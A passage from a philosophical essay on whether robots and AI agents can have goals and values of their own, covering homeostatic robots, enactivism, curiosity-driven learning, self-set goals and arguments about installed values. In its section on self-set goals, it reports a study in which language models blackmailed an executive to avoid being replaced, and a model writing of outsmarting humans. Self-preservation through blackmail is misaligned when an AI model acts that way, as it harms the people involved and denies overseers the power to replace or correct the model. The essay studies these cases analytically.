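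The evidence that π0.7 detects its own errors is weaker than it may look. Its training data includes failed attempts, and people marked the segments in which a robot had made a mistake. When π0.7 is running, its input always includes the line "Mistake: false". This steers it towards the kind of movement that people had not marked as mistaken. Because the line never changes, it can't indicate whether the robot has just made a mistake. Picking up a dropped cup would not show error detection either, because the robot could be responding to a cup on the floor without registering that anything had gone wrong. Stronger evidence would be a robot that takes a jug for a cup, finds that it does not fit the cup rack, puts it with the jugs, and sorts the next jug correctly.

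For inference, the best example is the request "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", one of the complex instructions on which π0.7 improved on earlier models. To succeed, the network has to connect soup with a spoon, which it presumably learned to do from text and pictures. This is more than Brandom's parrot could do. But a single connection like this could be a fixed association, while a person with the concept SPOON can draw many conclusions from it. To test for the concept CUP, researchers could check whether the robot keeps a full cup level, avoids putting a cup upside down over a candle, and offers a cup when a guest asks for water and the glasses are dirty, provided its trainers had not demonstrated these cases.

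π0.7 does best on recombination. Putting dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub takes two familiar kinds of object and two familiar destinations and pairs them the other way round. This is the pattern the generality constraint asks for, on a small scale. A proper test would use more pairs. With ten objects and ten places there are 100 instructions of the form "put the cup in the drawer". Researchers could train the robot on 60 of them, make sure that the other 40 appear nowhere in its robot data, and report the result for each of the 40. A high average could conceal that the robot never managed anything new with the drawer.

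They should also record which object the robot reached for and where it took it, as well as whether it succeeded. If a robot heads for the right drawer with the cup but fumbles the handle, the problem is its grip. If it neatly puts the cup in the sink because cups went there in training, it has the same problem as the agent that ran past the coin.

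## Systems that maintain themselves or choose their own goals

A person tells π0.7 which cup to move, and engineers decided that the CoinRun agent would earn points for coins. Neither system chose what to pursue, and neither has anything to lose if it fails. One of the two main proposals for what would make a goal a system's own is that pursuing it must help keep the system in existence. The other is that the system must have set the goal itself. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does well by the first standard but badly by the second, since it could hardly have decided to pursue anything else. A robot that decided on its own to knock over toys would have set its own goal, but pursuing that goal wouldn't help keep the robot in existence.

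### A robot with its eyes swapped

People who wear goggles that swap left and right reach to the wrong side at first, but with enough practice they can get about again. Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) looked for the same recovery in a simulated robot. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (Santos, Husbands and Froese, 2010) describes his model as a minimal replication of a 1962 experiment on a person.

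The robot has two light sensors, two wheels, and a small network of simulated neurons between them. Its task is to drive up to a light, then to the next one when that light goes out and another comes on. Each neuron has a firing rate between 0 and 1. As long as the rate stays in a middle range, from about 0.12 to 0.88, the connections leading into the neuron keep their strengths. When the rate leaves that range, the connections start to change. A rule for this can have the form

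Δ*w* = *η* × *p* × *z*₁ × *z*₂

Here *w* is the strength of a connection, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons, and *η* sets how fast the strength changes. The factor *p* is 0 while the receiving neuron is in range, negative when it fires too much, and positive when it fires too little. Suppose *η* is 0.1, *p* is −0.5, and the two neurons fire at 0.8 and 0.95. The change is −0.038, so a connection of strength 2 drops to 1.962 and keeps dropping until the receiving neuron is back in range.

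The idea goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In the 1940s he built the homeostat, a machine that reset its own connections whenever one of its variables went out of bounds, and kept resetting them until it reached a stable arrangement.

Di Paolo set the network's other parameters by simulated evolution, favoring robots that reached the lights and kept their neurons in range. He did not swap any robot's sensors during evolution.

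When he then swapped the sensors, the robots could no longer approach lights, because a robot that turns towards the brighter side will turn away from it once its left sensor detects what is on the right. In most cases the neurons also went out of range, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

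The robot recovers because evolution favoured networks whose neurons stay in range while it approaches lights, so a network whose neurons are back in range will often be one that approaches lights. Nothing in the robot measures whether it is getting closer to a light. If its neurons happened to stay in range while it drove into the dark, its connections would not change and it would keep driving that way.

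The robot still approaches lights, but with different wiring, so it has changed its means and kept its goal. Even if we say that its final goal is to keep its neurons in range and that approaching lights is a subgoal, it has changed neither. Its recovery is still more impressive than the adjustment made by the wall-avoiding robot, which lowered its threshold after every bump, because that robot's designer had foreseen the bumps and decided which number should change.

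A later model comes closer to a change in weights. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) simulated an agent that could approach either of two kinds of light. Its neurons had two separate stable ranges, and artificial evolution had linked each range with approaching one kind. The agent approached one kind of light for a long time and then switched to the other, but it did not start to pursue anything else. No number in the agent represented how much it preferred either light, but its behaviour changed as if such a number had changed.

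### Why a cell might have goals

A neuron that fires at 0.95 does not harm the robot. The limits matter only because Di Paolo set them, and the robot would continue to exist even if its neurons never returned to the allowed range. Di Paolo himself argued in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003) that robots like this one lack purposes of their own. He is now a leading proponent of enactivism, which explains the mind through how living bodies maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings.

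Enactivists start from autopoiesis, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s for what distinguishes living things. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces the components that keep the network running and form the boundary that makes it a distinct thing. A cell's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the metabolism needs. Maturana and Varela called other systems allopoietic. A car factory is allopoietic because it produces cars, while people from outside build and repair the factory.

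The argument from autopoiesis to goals starts from the fact that a cell exists only while its processes continue, and these need energy and materials from outside. Events around the cell therefore affect whether it survives. This gives a standard by which sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. In 2005, Di Paolo added that autopoiesis alone is too crude, since a system either keeps producing itself or falls apart. To treat some conditions as better than others, the system must also register that it is drifting towards breakdown and counteract the drift, which he called adaptivity. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde accordingly required an agent to be an individual that maintains itself, to be a source of activity, and to regulate that activity by norms that come from its own need to continue.

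In 2010, Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a simulation of a cell that changes direction more often when its metabolism slows down. The cell therefore tends to move towards whatever speeds up its metabolism, without needing a sensor for any particular food. If a new chemical appears that the cell can live on, it will start to move towards that too. It thus acquires a new subgoal that nobody had to program, although its final goal, if it has one, is still to keep its metabolism going.

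The argument is weakest where it moves from "makes a difference to whether it continues" to "is good or bad for it". A candle flame also depends on its own activity, since it melts the wax that feeds it, but a draught is not bad for the flame in any sense that gives the flame a goal. Enactivists can reply that a flame makes no boundary and does nothing to counter the draught. But they also say that the robot with swapped sensors has no goals of its own, even though it does counter disturbances. They must therefore hold that regulation gives a system goals only if the system regulates its own existence.

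An engineer could try to meet this condition easily, by making a robot erase its own program when its battery runs flat. Its existence as a working robot would then depend on finding the charger, yet it seems strange that an erasing routine could give it a purpose. Enactivists would reply that the robot still doesn't produce its program, battery or body. That reply is consistent, but it rests almost entirely on self-production, and it is hard to say why making one's own parts should matter so much more than needing them.

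### Parthemore and Whitby on "autonomous" robots

In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, Parthemore and Whitby (2012) use autopoiesis to say which agents we can hold responsible for what they do. Such an agent must have a suitable body in a suitable physical and cultural setting, be alive, have sophisticated concepts, be aware of itself, and be able to communicate through signs. By "alive" they mean something close to autopoietic. They call autopoietic systems autonomous in a strong sense, and think allopoietic ones at most appear autonomous.

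This doesn't exclude artefacts as such. Maturana and Varela defined living things by their organization, not their materials, and even called them machines. Parthemore and Whitby likewise allow for a moral agent that isn't biological in the usual way and didn't evolve. They ask any researcher who claims that a non-living machine is a moral agent to explain why we should believe it. They present the requirements as a place to start looking and reject any single pass-or-fail test.

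Parthemore and Whitby's example of misleading language is the "autonomous" military robot. Philosophers who call something autonomous often assume that it has concepts and is aware of itself, but robot builders may mean only that no person, or hardly any, is directly controlling it at the moment. Parthemore and Whitby say that the robots in use have no true autonomy in Maturana and Varela's sense. They worry that people partly blame robots that appear autonomous. If a robot malfunctions and kills a dozen civilians, they want its operator, its manufacturer and those who gave the orders to bear the responsibility, ideally under an agreement made beforehand. They also object to the phrase "killed by a drone" when a soldier was using the drone.

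The argument about blame is sound, but it hardly needs autopoiesis. A bacterium produces itself and so is autonomous in the strong sense, yet nobody would blame it for an infection. It lacks the other requirements, above all a concept of itself as the one who acted. The drone lacks this concept too, so it would not be to blame even if it produced its own parts.

### What survival leaves out

If goals come from the need to stay in existence, most of what people do is hard to explain. Someone who learns Welsh in retirement will not live longer for it, and a hunger striker pursues a goal that may kill her. The enactive account bases a system's goals on what keeps that same system going, so it can't explain these goals by saying that curiosity or stubbornness helped our ancestors survive. That would explain why people have such traits, but it would make their goals depend on what kept other people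 alive.

Enactivists have a better reply, which Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). Like a body, a habit maintains itself. Each performance strengthens the nerves, muscles and circumstances that make the next one likely. A person's habits support one another and together form a way of life, which can break down while the body stays healthy. On this view, the retired learner's Welsh matters to her because it helps to sustain her way of life.

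This account covers far more human goals, but it also covers self-maintaining habits that nobody would call goals, such as nail-biting. A smoking habit maintains itself very effectively, even when the smoker wants above all to quit. The habit and the wish to quit both belong to patterns that keep themselves going, so we cannot use self-maintenance to identify which of them is the smoker's own goal.

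Exploration is another difficulty. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) cites the psychologist Robert White, who argued that the needs for food, sex and physical safety cannot explain why animals, and especially people, explore. He proposed that exploring can be rewarding in itself. Infants show this clearly, often ignoring the toy an adult has picked for them and playing with keys instead.

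### Rewarding progress in prediction

Oudeyer and colleagues wanted a robot that would find things to learn on its own. Roboticists usually planned the learning by hand, designing a separate reward for each task and starting the robot on easier versions. This would be impractical for a robot that had to learn thousands of tasks, and people are bad at guessing which versions will be easier for a robot. So the researchers gave their robot one general reward that was not tied to any particular task.

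One way for a robot to choose its own goals is to seek novelty. It can learn to predict what its sensors will report after each action, while a second program learns to predict how wrong those predictions will be. Several earlier robots chose the action with the largest expected error, which works if everything is learnable. But a robot in a real room may bounce unpredictably when it runs fast into a wall, and it will then keep running into the wall because the expected error stays high.

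Rewarding a *fall* in the error avoids this, because the bounces never get more predictable. But it matters which errors the robot compares. Suppose it has been trying to grip a ball, with an average error of 0.8, and then turns to look at a chair, with an average error of 0.2. Its error has fallen by 0.6 although it has learned nothing, so a robot that compared its latest errors with those just before would collect rewards by switching back and forth. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore had the robot sort its experiences into groups of similar situations and compare errors only within a group. Learning progress is

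*L* = *ē*(earlier) − *ē*(recent)

where *ē* is the average error over a number of predictions in similar situations. The example below uses three predictions for each average.

| Activity | Earlier errors | Recent errors | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the floor | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| Running into the wall | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0 |
| Biting a toy | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 |

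The robot keeps biting the toy. Once it can predict the results, its errors level off, *L* drops to 0, and any activity at which it is still improving becomes more attractive. The robot also acts at random some of the time, because otherwise it would never discover other activities at which it could improve.

They first tried this on a simulated robot that shared a room with a toy and could make sounds of different pitches. The toy jumped to the robot at one range of pitches, stopped at another, and moved at random at a third. The robot had to predict how far away the toy would be. It concentrated first on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, the easiest case because the distance was always the same. Later it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, and largely ignored those that made the toy move at random.

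The second experiment used a real robot, Sony's robot dog AIBO, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, swing a leg to bash things, and crouch to bite. It could detect whether an object was in view, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something in front of it was swinging. One toy on the mat was suitable for biting and another for bashing. The robot first moved more or less at random, then concentrated on one kind of action at a time, regardless of where the toys were. After that it started to aim at the toys, but often in ways that had no effect, such as trying to bite the one it could only bash. In the end it mostly bit the toy it could bite and bashed the one it could bash.

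In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues call the robot's development "task-independent" because nobody had programmed this sequence. The designers did choose the actions, sensors and toys, which limited what could interest the robot. The robot's subgoals changed, as when it sought out biting while that brought progress and gave it up afterwards. But its final goal was to make progress, and like the Pioneer robot's curiosity, this was a goal that the designers had installed and the robot could not give up.

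Learning progress also doesn't measure whether something is worth learning. A kitchen robot rewarded for learning progress might spend a morning dropping eggs from different heights, because its predictions of the splash would keep improving. Children do similar things, but they can come to understand that the eggs could be put to better use.

### Agents that set themselves goals

The robot on the play mat tries to predict what will happen, but it doesn't yet aim for a particular outcome. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, distinguish rewards based on knowledge from rewards based on competence. With competence-based rewards, the agent sets itself a goal, such as getting the ball into the corner, and is rewarded for how well it does or how fast it improves. Researchers call such agents autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal".

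Engineers often treat goal selection as part of what makes a machine autonomous. In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis lists five functions, including choosing the goal that best suits the situation. A thermostat has a fixed set of goals and a simple rule for pursuing them, so he counts it as automated rather than autonomous. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he distinguishes an agent's mission from its goals. A self-driving car can switch its goal from overtaking to parking while its mission stays the same. He also holds that an agent is more autonomous when it can pursue a richer set of goals.

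By that measure, a car becomes more autonomous when its makers add parking to its list of goals. This is a sensible way to compare cars, but however long the list gets, the makers may have put every goal on it. In Sifakis's scheme, transient goals such as parking are subgoals. Invariant goals, such as never hitting anything, are closer to final goals, and the scheme does not require the car to be able to question them.

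Language models have made it much easier for an agent to come up with goals, because it can write them as sentences. Voyager, a 2023 program that played Minecraft, used GPT-4 to suggest its next task based on its inventory and location. It found about three times as many kinds of item as earlier programs. But its prompt gave GPT-4 the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, so every task GPT-4 suggested was a subgoal of that aim.

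An agent with so many possible goals needs a way to tell which are worth practising. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Loris Gaven, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a language-model agent in a text game where it could grow plants by watering them and then use the plants to raise animals. Many goals in the game were impossible, such as growing furniture. Measuring progress on each goal separately would have taken far too many attempts, so the agent learned to predict its chance of success from the wording of a goal. Getting better at growing one vegetable therefore raised its estimate for others. If the estimate for a goal rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the progress was 0.3, and the agent practised that goal more. Of the methods the researchers compared, only this one let the agent master the whole range of goals, including after they changed the set of goals. The researchers supplied the goals, so the agent revised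 only which subgoals to work on.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, trains a language model on short programming puzzles that it writes itself. The model tries to solve each puzzle, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or 0 if it always or never succeeds. A puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one that it solves in six earns 0.25. Models trained this way did better on average in tests of coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

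This reward favours hard puzzles whether or not the model is getting better at them. A puzzle that the model solves one time in eight, and will never solve more often, keeps getting a reward of 0.875, so it could trap the model as the wall trapped the novelty-seeking robots. Here too the model produces only subgoals, because the rule for rewarding puzzles stays fixed.

While devising a puzzle, one of Zhao's models wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The researchers reported this as a safety concern. The statement is poor evidence that the model had acquired a new final goal, because the researchers had asked it for challenging puzzles and it had learned to write from people, who say such things. To find out, we would have to test whether the stated aim influenced the model's behavior on tasks unrelated to the puzzles.

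It would be stronger evidence of autonomy if an agent took up a project without being asked. Stefan Szeider tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). He gave language-model agents a memory and let them run in a continuous loop without a task, in 18 runs using six models from four companies. In some runs the agent planned and carried out projects over many cycles. In others it designed studies of its own thinking or wrote philosophy about its own nature. The behavior depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same kind of thing in every run.

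These projects are the best candidates so far for goals that an agent set for itself, because they served no assigned task. But each model behaved consistently, which suggests that training had already determined what kind of thing it would do. A model trained to be useful may also treat an empty instruction as a request to produce something. If so, the project is a subgoal of a trained tendency to respond. Even if it isn't, the agent acquired a goal where it had none, rather than replacing one final goal with another.

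Some agents have also acted as if they wanted to continue existing. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. This could be partly because the model had a goal its replacement would not share, so it had to survive to achieve that goal. The researchers therefore also ran a version without that conflict, and models still resorted to blackmail.

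The enactivists would not accept this blackmail as what they were asking for, though it looks similar, because a model's file does not decay if the model does nothing, and blackmail does not help to produce the file. The behaviour is consistent with either a final goal of survival or a pattern learned from many stories in which a threatened character fights back, and we can't tell which from the blackmail rate alone.

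### Whether a goal can change without a concept of it

The robot with swapped sensors regained its old behaviour without a concept of light, and the robot on the play mat lost interest in biting without a concept of biting or of interest. So a system can change its means, weights and subgoals without a concept of what it is pursuing. Final goals could presumably change the same way. If a fault in the play-mat robot's memory turned its reward for progress into a reward for noise, the robot would have a new final goal, but it would be odd to say that it had revised the old one.

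Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, think such systems lack something, because an event matters to a system only if the system sees itself as having goals that the event helps or hinders. They reject the claim that only living things can have motives of their own, because a bacterium follows rules just as a program does. If meaning could develop from that beginning, they see no reason it could not develop in software.

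Botelho and colleagues wrote a program that starts with no information about its goals and learns them by observing what it does. Suppose it moves lettered blocks, and every session ends with A on top of B. It records that its behaviour can be described as aiming to get A onto B. It also learns what each move requires and changes, so it can work out that taking C off B contributed to the result. The researchers distinguish systems that only interpret themselves in this way from systems that also act to achieve the goals they have found, and they describe a design for the second kind.

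A program that learns its goals from its own behaviour can get them wrong. If the CoinRun agent had observed itself in training, it would have recorded both the coin and the end wall as goals, and it could not have found out which one it would pursue when they were in different places. Botelho and colleagues can accept this, since they say that a system may see itself as having goals even if goals do not determine its behaviour. But an agent that intends to revise its goals needs to know which ones determine its behaviour.

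The blocks program also has a record called "Goal", which McDermott would have wanted renamed. The record would still have substantial content under another name. It has parts, so the program could also represent B being on A, and it connects the end state with the moves that led there. But the program has no way to evaluate whether having A on B is worth the effort.

That question is where a concept of the goal starts to matter, as Kirsh argued about managing desires. Imagine a woman who collects stamps for their own sake and learns that her dealer steals them from pensioners. She may stop collecting because she has connected it with theft for the first time, even though the stamps themselves have not disappointed her. To make that connection, she has to be able to think about collecting stamps in combination with other things. The play-mat robot can't do this. Even if its bashing frightened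 a baby, it would stop only once bashing had become predictable.

A language-model agent has the means to form such combinations, since it can write that its project is costing the operator money. To test whether what it writes governs what it does, researchers could repeat Szeider's experiment and tell the agent halfway through a project that someone pays for every step. If the agent apologized but carried on, it would have kept its goal despite writing the right sentence. If it dropped the project and also picked cheaper ones afterwards, without a rule about costs in its instructions, that would be evidence that it had changed its goal for a reason. To rule out obedience, the researchers should also try news that gives the agent no reason to stop, such as that someone earns money from every step.

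## A robot with installed values: whether being designed rules out autonomy

Suppose a company builds a robot for a care home. It passes all four tests for having concepts, can give reasons for what it does, and reviews its goals every evening. The company's engineers installed its initial values, which are the residents' comfort, a quiet building and telling the truth. A year later, the robot notices that the residents of the quietest corridor never talk to anyone, and it gives up quiet as a final goal. No existing robot can do all this, but the example raises the question of whether a robot's origin could prevent it from being autonomous even if it had every ability that autonomy requires.

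### Ann, Beth and the dean

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele described a case in which the origin of a person's values seems to matter a great deal. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has considered over many years. The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth those values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows about this. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

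Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. They now have the same values and would reach the same conclusions about those values, so the difference must lie in how each woman acquired hers. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that several other authors also require an autonomous agent's past to be free of certain kinds of manipulation.

On Mele's 1995 account, a value is not authentically an agent's own if she was compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion herself. A compelled value is one she cannot shed, that is, cannot get rid of or greatly weaken. A woman who trained herself to be so honest that she can no longer lie could still count as having that value authentically, because she arranged it herself. Mele also considered an agent with no earlier values to erase. If a devil creates a person with values she cannot shed, those values are compelled too.

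### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument

The care-home robot resembles the person the devil made. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use this resemblance to argue that robots cannot be morally responsible. Other philosophers had usually picked an ability that robots lack, such as the ability to suffer, and argued that responsibility requires it. Roboticists could always reply that they would build it into the next generation. To avoid that reply, Hakli and Mäkelä grant robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

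1. An agent does not have a value autonomously if it cannot shed the value and did not arrange this itself.
2. A robot will not do or learn anything without an objective, so its makers have to install at least one, such as a reward function to maximize.
3. The robot cannot shed that objective.
4. Therefore, the robot does not have the objective autonomously, which undermines its responsibility for the actions that stem from it.

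They restated their case in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) and added that if robots cannot be moral agents, they also cannot share responsibility for what they do together with people.

The argument goes from a lack of autonomy to a lack of responsibility, but the reverse inference would not work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, someone might govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and so might do wrong without being to blame. A robot that nobody should blame could therefore still be autonomous.

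Only premise 2 of Hakli and Mäkelä's argument concerns where the objective came from, although they present the argument as one about history. Premise 3 concerns what the robot can do now, and the argument fails without it, as Mele's example of Athena shows. Athena comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values, and she can shed any of them. Mele sees no reason she couldn't hold those values autonomously from the start, even though, like the robot, she did not choose them.

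Hakli and Mäkelä can keep premise 3 only if they deny that the robot can review all its values and drop any it finds unjustified. But their argument then depends on the robot lacking an ability, which is the kind of argument they wanted to avoid.

They could answer that no engineer can supply this ability, because a robot without any objective would stop doing anything. But this shows only that the robot needs some objective at any given time, not that it must always keep the same one. The care-home robot could stop valuing quiet because it values comfort. It might then come to value the residents' independence, and later give comfort less weight because too much help makes people helpless. Over ten years it could replace every value it started with while always having an objective.

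It is also doubtful that a reward function is one of the robot's values. The CoinRun agent's trainers rewarded it for collecting coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level instead. The relevant goals are the ones training has made the system pursue, and these depend on the network's parameters. Most trained networks cannot change their own parameters while in use, so premise 3 is plausible for them. But this limit comes from how engineers build these networks, not from the mere fact that they were built.

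### Genes, upbringing and a child's first good deed

An obvious reply to Hakli and Mäkelä is that people don't choose their starting values either. Genes and upbringing supply them, and a person nobody had brought up might have nothing we would call values. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the problem is how the robot's character was determined from outside, not the fact that it was. They contrast the robot with a mercenary who got his values from a tyrannical father. After years of killing, he begins to doubt those values, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist.

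The mercenary can shed values that others gave him, but this is again an ability he has now. If the care-home robot could do the same, the comparison would count in favour of its autonomy. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, so natural selection could compel values too. A mother may be unable to stop caring about her child, and she did not make herself this way. Unless natural selection differs from engineering in some relevant way, her care would not be autonomous.

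One way to distinguish them is to say that only other agents can take away someone's autonomy. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias developed a version of this view in *Defeating Manipulation Arguments* (2017), using another of Mele's cases. The goddess Diana puts together a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. On Deery and Nahmias's view, Ernie does not act freely because Diana's choice is the causal source of his action. Roughly, this means that her choice is more stably connected with the action across different circumstances than any other earlier cause is.

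Engineers seldom have that kind of control. If the care-home robot refuses to lie on its first morning, the refusal may well come from the engineers' decision to install honesty. If it starts a choir four years later because of what it has learned about lonely residents, that action is much less closely connected to anything the engineers chose. On this view, the robot could act autonomously in starting the choir but not in refusing to lie.

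When a child is first responsible for something he does, such as being kind to a playmate, he cannot already have been responsible for the values that led him to do it. The philosopher Michael McKenna concludes that the child's starting values are just luck, and that how he got them makes no difference to whether he is slightly responsible. If so, how a new robot got its values should make no difference either.

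Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, disagrees about children. Suppose manipulators give a kind little boy, Mickey, a rascal's values overnight, and he gleefully does something nasty in the morning. It seems unfair to blame him. Mele says this is because Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his behaviour, his new values are very different from his old ones, and he probably would not have done anything nasty without the manipulators. None of this applies to a new robot, because it had no earlier values to replace.

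Mele now defends only a negative condition, which says what kind of history an agent must not have. An agent is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

- for years, the agent's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing
- the agent was responsible for having those values
- manipulators recently reversed them without the agent's consent
- the new values ensure that the agent does it

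This condition does not count against the care-home robot on its first morning. Mele leaves open whether an agent that has only just come into existence can be responsible for what it does. The condition would apply if the robot spent five years working out its own values and the company then reset them overnight to make it sell insurance to the residents. The robot would then be in Beth's position, so on Mele's current view, a later change to its values threatens its autonomy more clearly than its original design does.

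### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, thought that how a person came to have her desires was irrelevant to whether she acts freely. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. An unwilling addict who takes the drug acts on his desire for it, though he wants a different desire to move him. On this view, a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her.

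The care-home robot could meet this condition. Suppose it wants to finish its rounds on time and also wants to stop and listen to a resident. If it wants the desire to listen to prevail, and that desire does prevail, the robot acts on the desire it wants to act on. Frankfurt, as quoted by Mele, says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that the person's desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of his mind, but engineers could design a robot whose desires met this requirement too.

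But Beth also meets the condition. She wants to work all day, and she wants that desire to guide her. Frankfurt has to say that she is now as responsible for working long hours as Ann is, which many people find hard to accept. Adding third-order desires would not help, because the brainwashers could install those as well.

John Christman tried to give history a role without making it decisive. According to Weimer's *Beyond History*, Christman holds that a value is autonomous only if the agent would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on an accurate account of how she acquired it. Weimer objects that her reaction would depend on the mind she has now. If Beth learned what the dean had done, she might be untroubled and go back to work, since nothing she still values gives her a reason to mind.

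Christman's condition suggests a useful test for machines, even if Weimer is right. Suppose the care-home robot prefers the company's own spare parts. Researchers could tell one copy that the company installed this preference because other parts cause fires, and tell another that the company installed it to increase profits. If only the second copy gave up the preference, it would be using information about its own history to assess what it values. If both copies defended the preference equally firmly, they might have no way to question it.

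### Matheson's two kinds of programming

Benjamin Matheson (2012), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Machines*, argues that androids, by which he means artificial beings that differ from people only in how they came to exist, can be morally responsible. He starts from a case by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, which leads him to kill White as an adult. Plum can respond to moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible. He then argues that Plum does not differ in any relevant way from a person whose upbringing, or the laws of nature, determined him to do the same.

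Matheson replies that it depends on what "program" means. Strong programming makes Bert reason selfishly whatever happens. Even if he meets someone who encourages him to think of others, the programming stops him whenever he is about to. Weak programming only arranges Cathy's brain early in life to resemble that of a child who grew up selfish. She still takes an active part in becoming selfish, and the right friend could have led her to develop differently.

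In Matheson's view, manipulation removes responsibility when it overrides something about the agent, as when an armed robber forces a customer to empty a till. Bert's programming overrides his attempts to think differently. Cathy's programming gives her the character she starts with, so it has nothing to override. An android like a human being would be weakly programmed, so Matheson concludes that it could be responsible.

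He suspects that anyone who still thinks Cathy is not responsible is imagining, perhaps without realizing it, that her programming suppresses a soul. He adds that souls would be irrelevant even if they existed, because we hold people responsible without knowing whether they have a soul, or whether they have the same one from day to day.

There may be another explanation. Suppose a chance mutation had arranged Cathy's brain in exactly the same way. If that arrangement suppressed a soul, it would do so whether programmers or a mutation produced it. Someone who excuses Cathy in the case of the programmers but not the mutation therefore cannot be thinking of a soul. They probably object to one person deciding what another will be like. That is a reasonable objection to what the programmers did, but we can blame them without excusing Cathy.

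Matheson's distinction is more convincing than his explanation of the intuition. It also fits the case of Beth, because the brainwashers overrode values she already had. For the care-home robot, the main question is then whether some part of its program would always stop it from giving up an installed value. Bert would be just as stuck if a tumour had the same effect as his programming, so the problem is what he cannot do.

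### Swampman and whose concept it is

This dispute parallels the argument that Allen's success in avoiding obstacles is no evidence that it has its designer's concept OBSTACLE. But that argument did not imply that people cannot have concepts they got from someone else, such as a teacher.

Whether something was implanted seems to matter less for concepts than for values. Suppose the dean's brainwashers also gave Beth the concept LOGARITHM. If she could use logarithms to solve new problems and correct her own mistakes, it would be odd to deny that she had the concept just because she hadn't studied it. She can check her use of the concept against the mathematics, but when she reviews her new love of work, she has to rely on other values that the brainwashers also chose.

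Donald Davidson, however, thought that the wrong origin could leave someone with no concepts. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes the tree and destroys his body. By coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts. In his view, Swampman does not recognize the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because he did not learn it from dealings with houses.

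Dretske's learning requirement has a similar result. Yet Swampman would pass all four tests for concepts on his first afternoon, since he could do everything with cups that Davidson could. After a month of handling cups, he would have a history of his own and would presumably have learned enough to satisfy Dretske, although he might still handle them exactly as he did on the first day. In that case, if he acquired the concept CUP during the month, it made no difference to what he could do.

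Origin matters more for thoughts about particular people. Suppose Davidson's friend Anna has an identical twin whom neither he nor Swampman has met. Davidson's thoughts about Anna are about her and not her twin because he knows her. Swampman has no such connection with either woman, so nothing in his past makes his thought be about one rather than the other. This is a good reason to think that origin helps determine what a thought is about, but a general concept such as CUP does not depend in the same way on having met a particular cup.

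Parthemore and Whitby require a moral agent to be alive but allow it a history as unusual as Swampman's. They say that history is critical for many practical reasons, but they do not require any particular kind. They report that the linguist Jordan Zlatev rejects this position in two papers, more strongly in the second. Yet they model their requirements on Zlatev's own hierarchy, in which life is the basis for consciousness, consciousness for the use of signs, and signs for language. So people can agree that meaning requires life and still disagree about whether it requires a past. In *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013), Parthemore and Whitby call the question about artefacts a useful way into the discussion but ultimately misleading.

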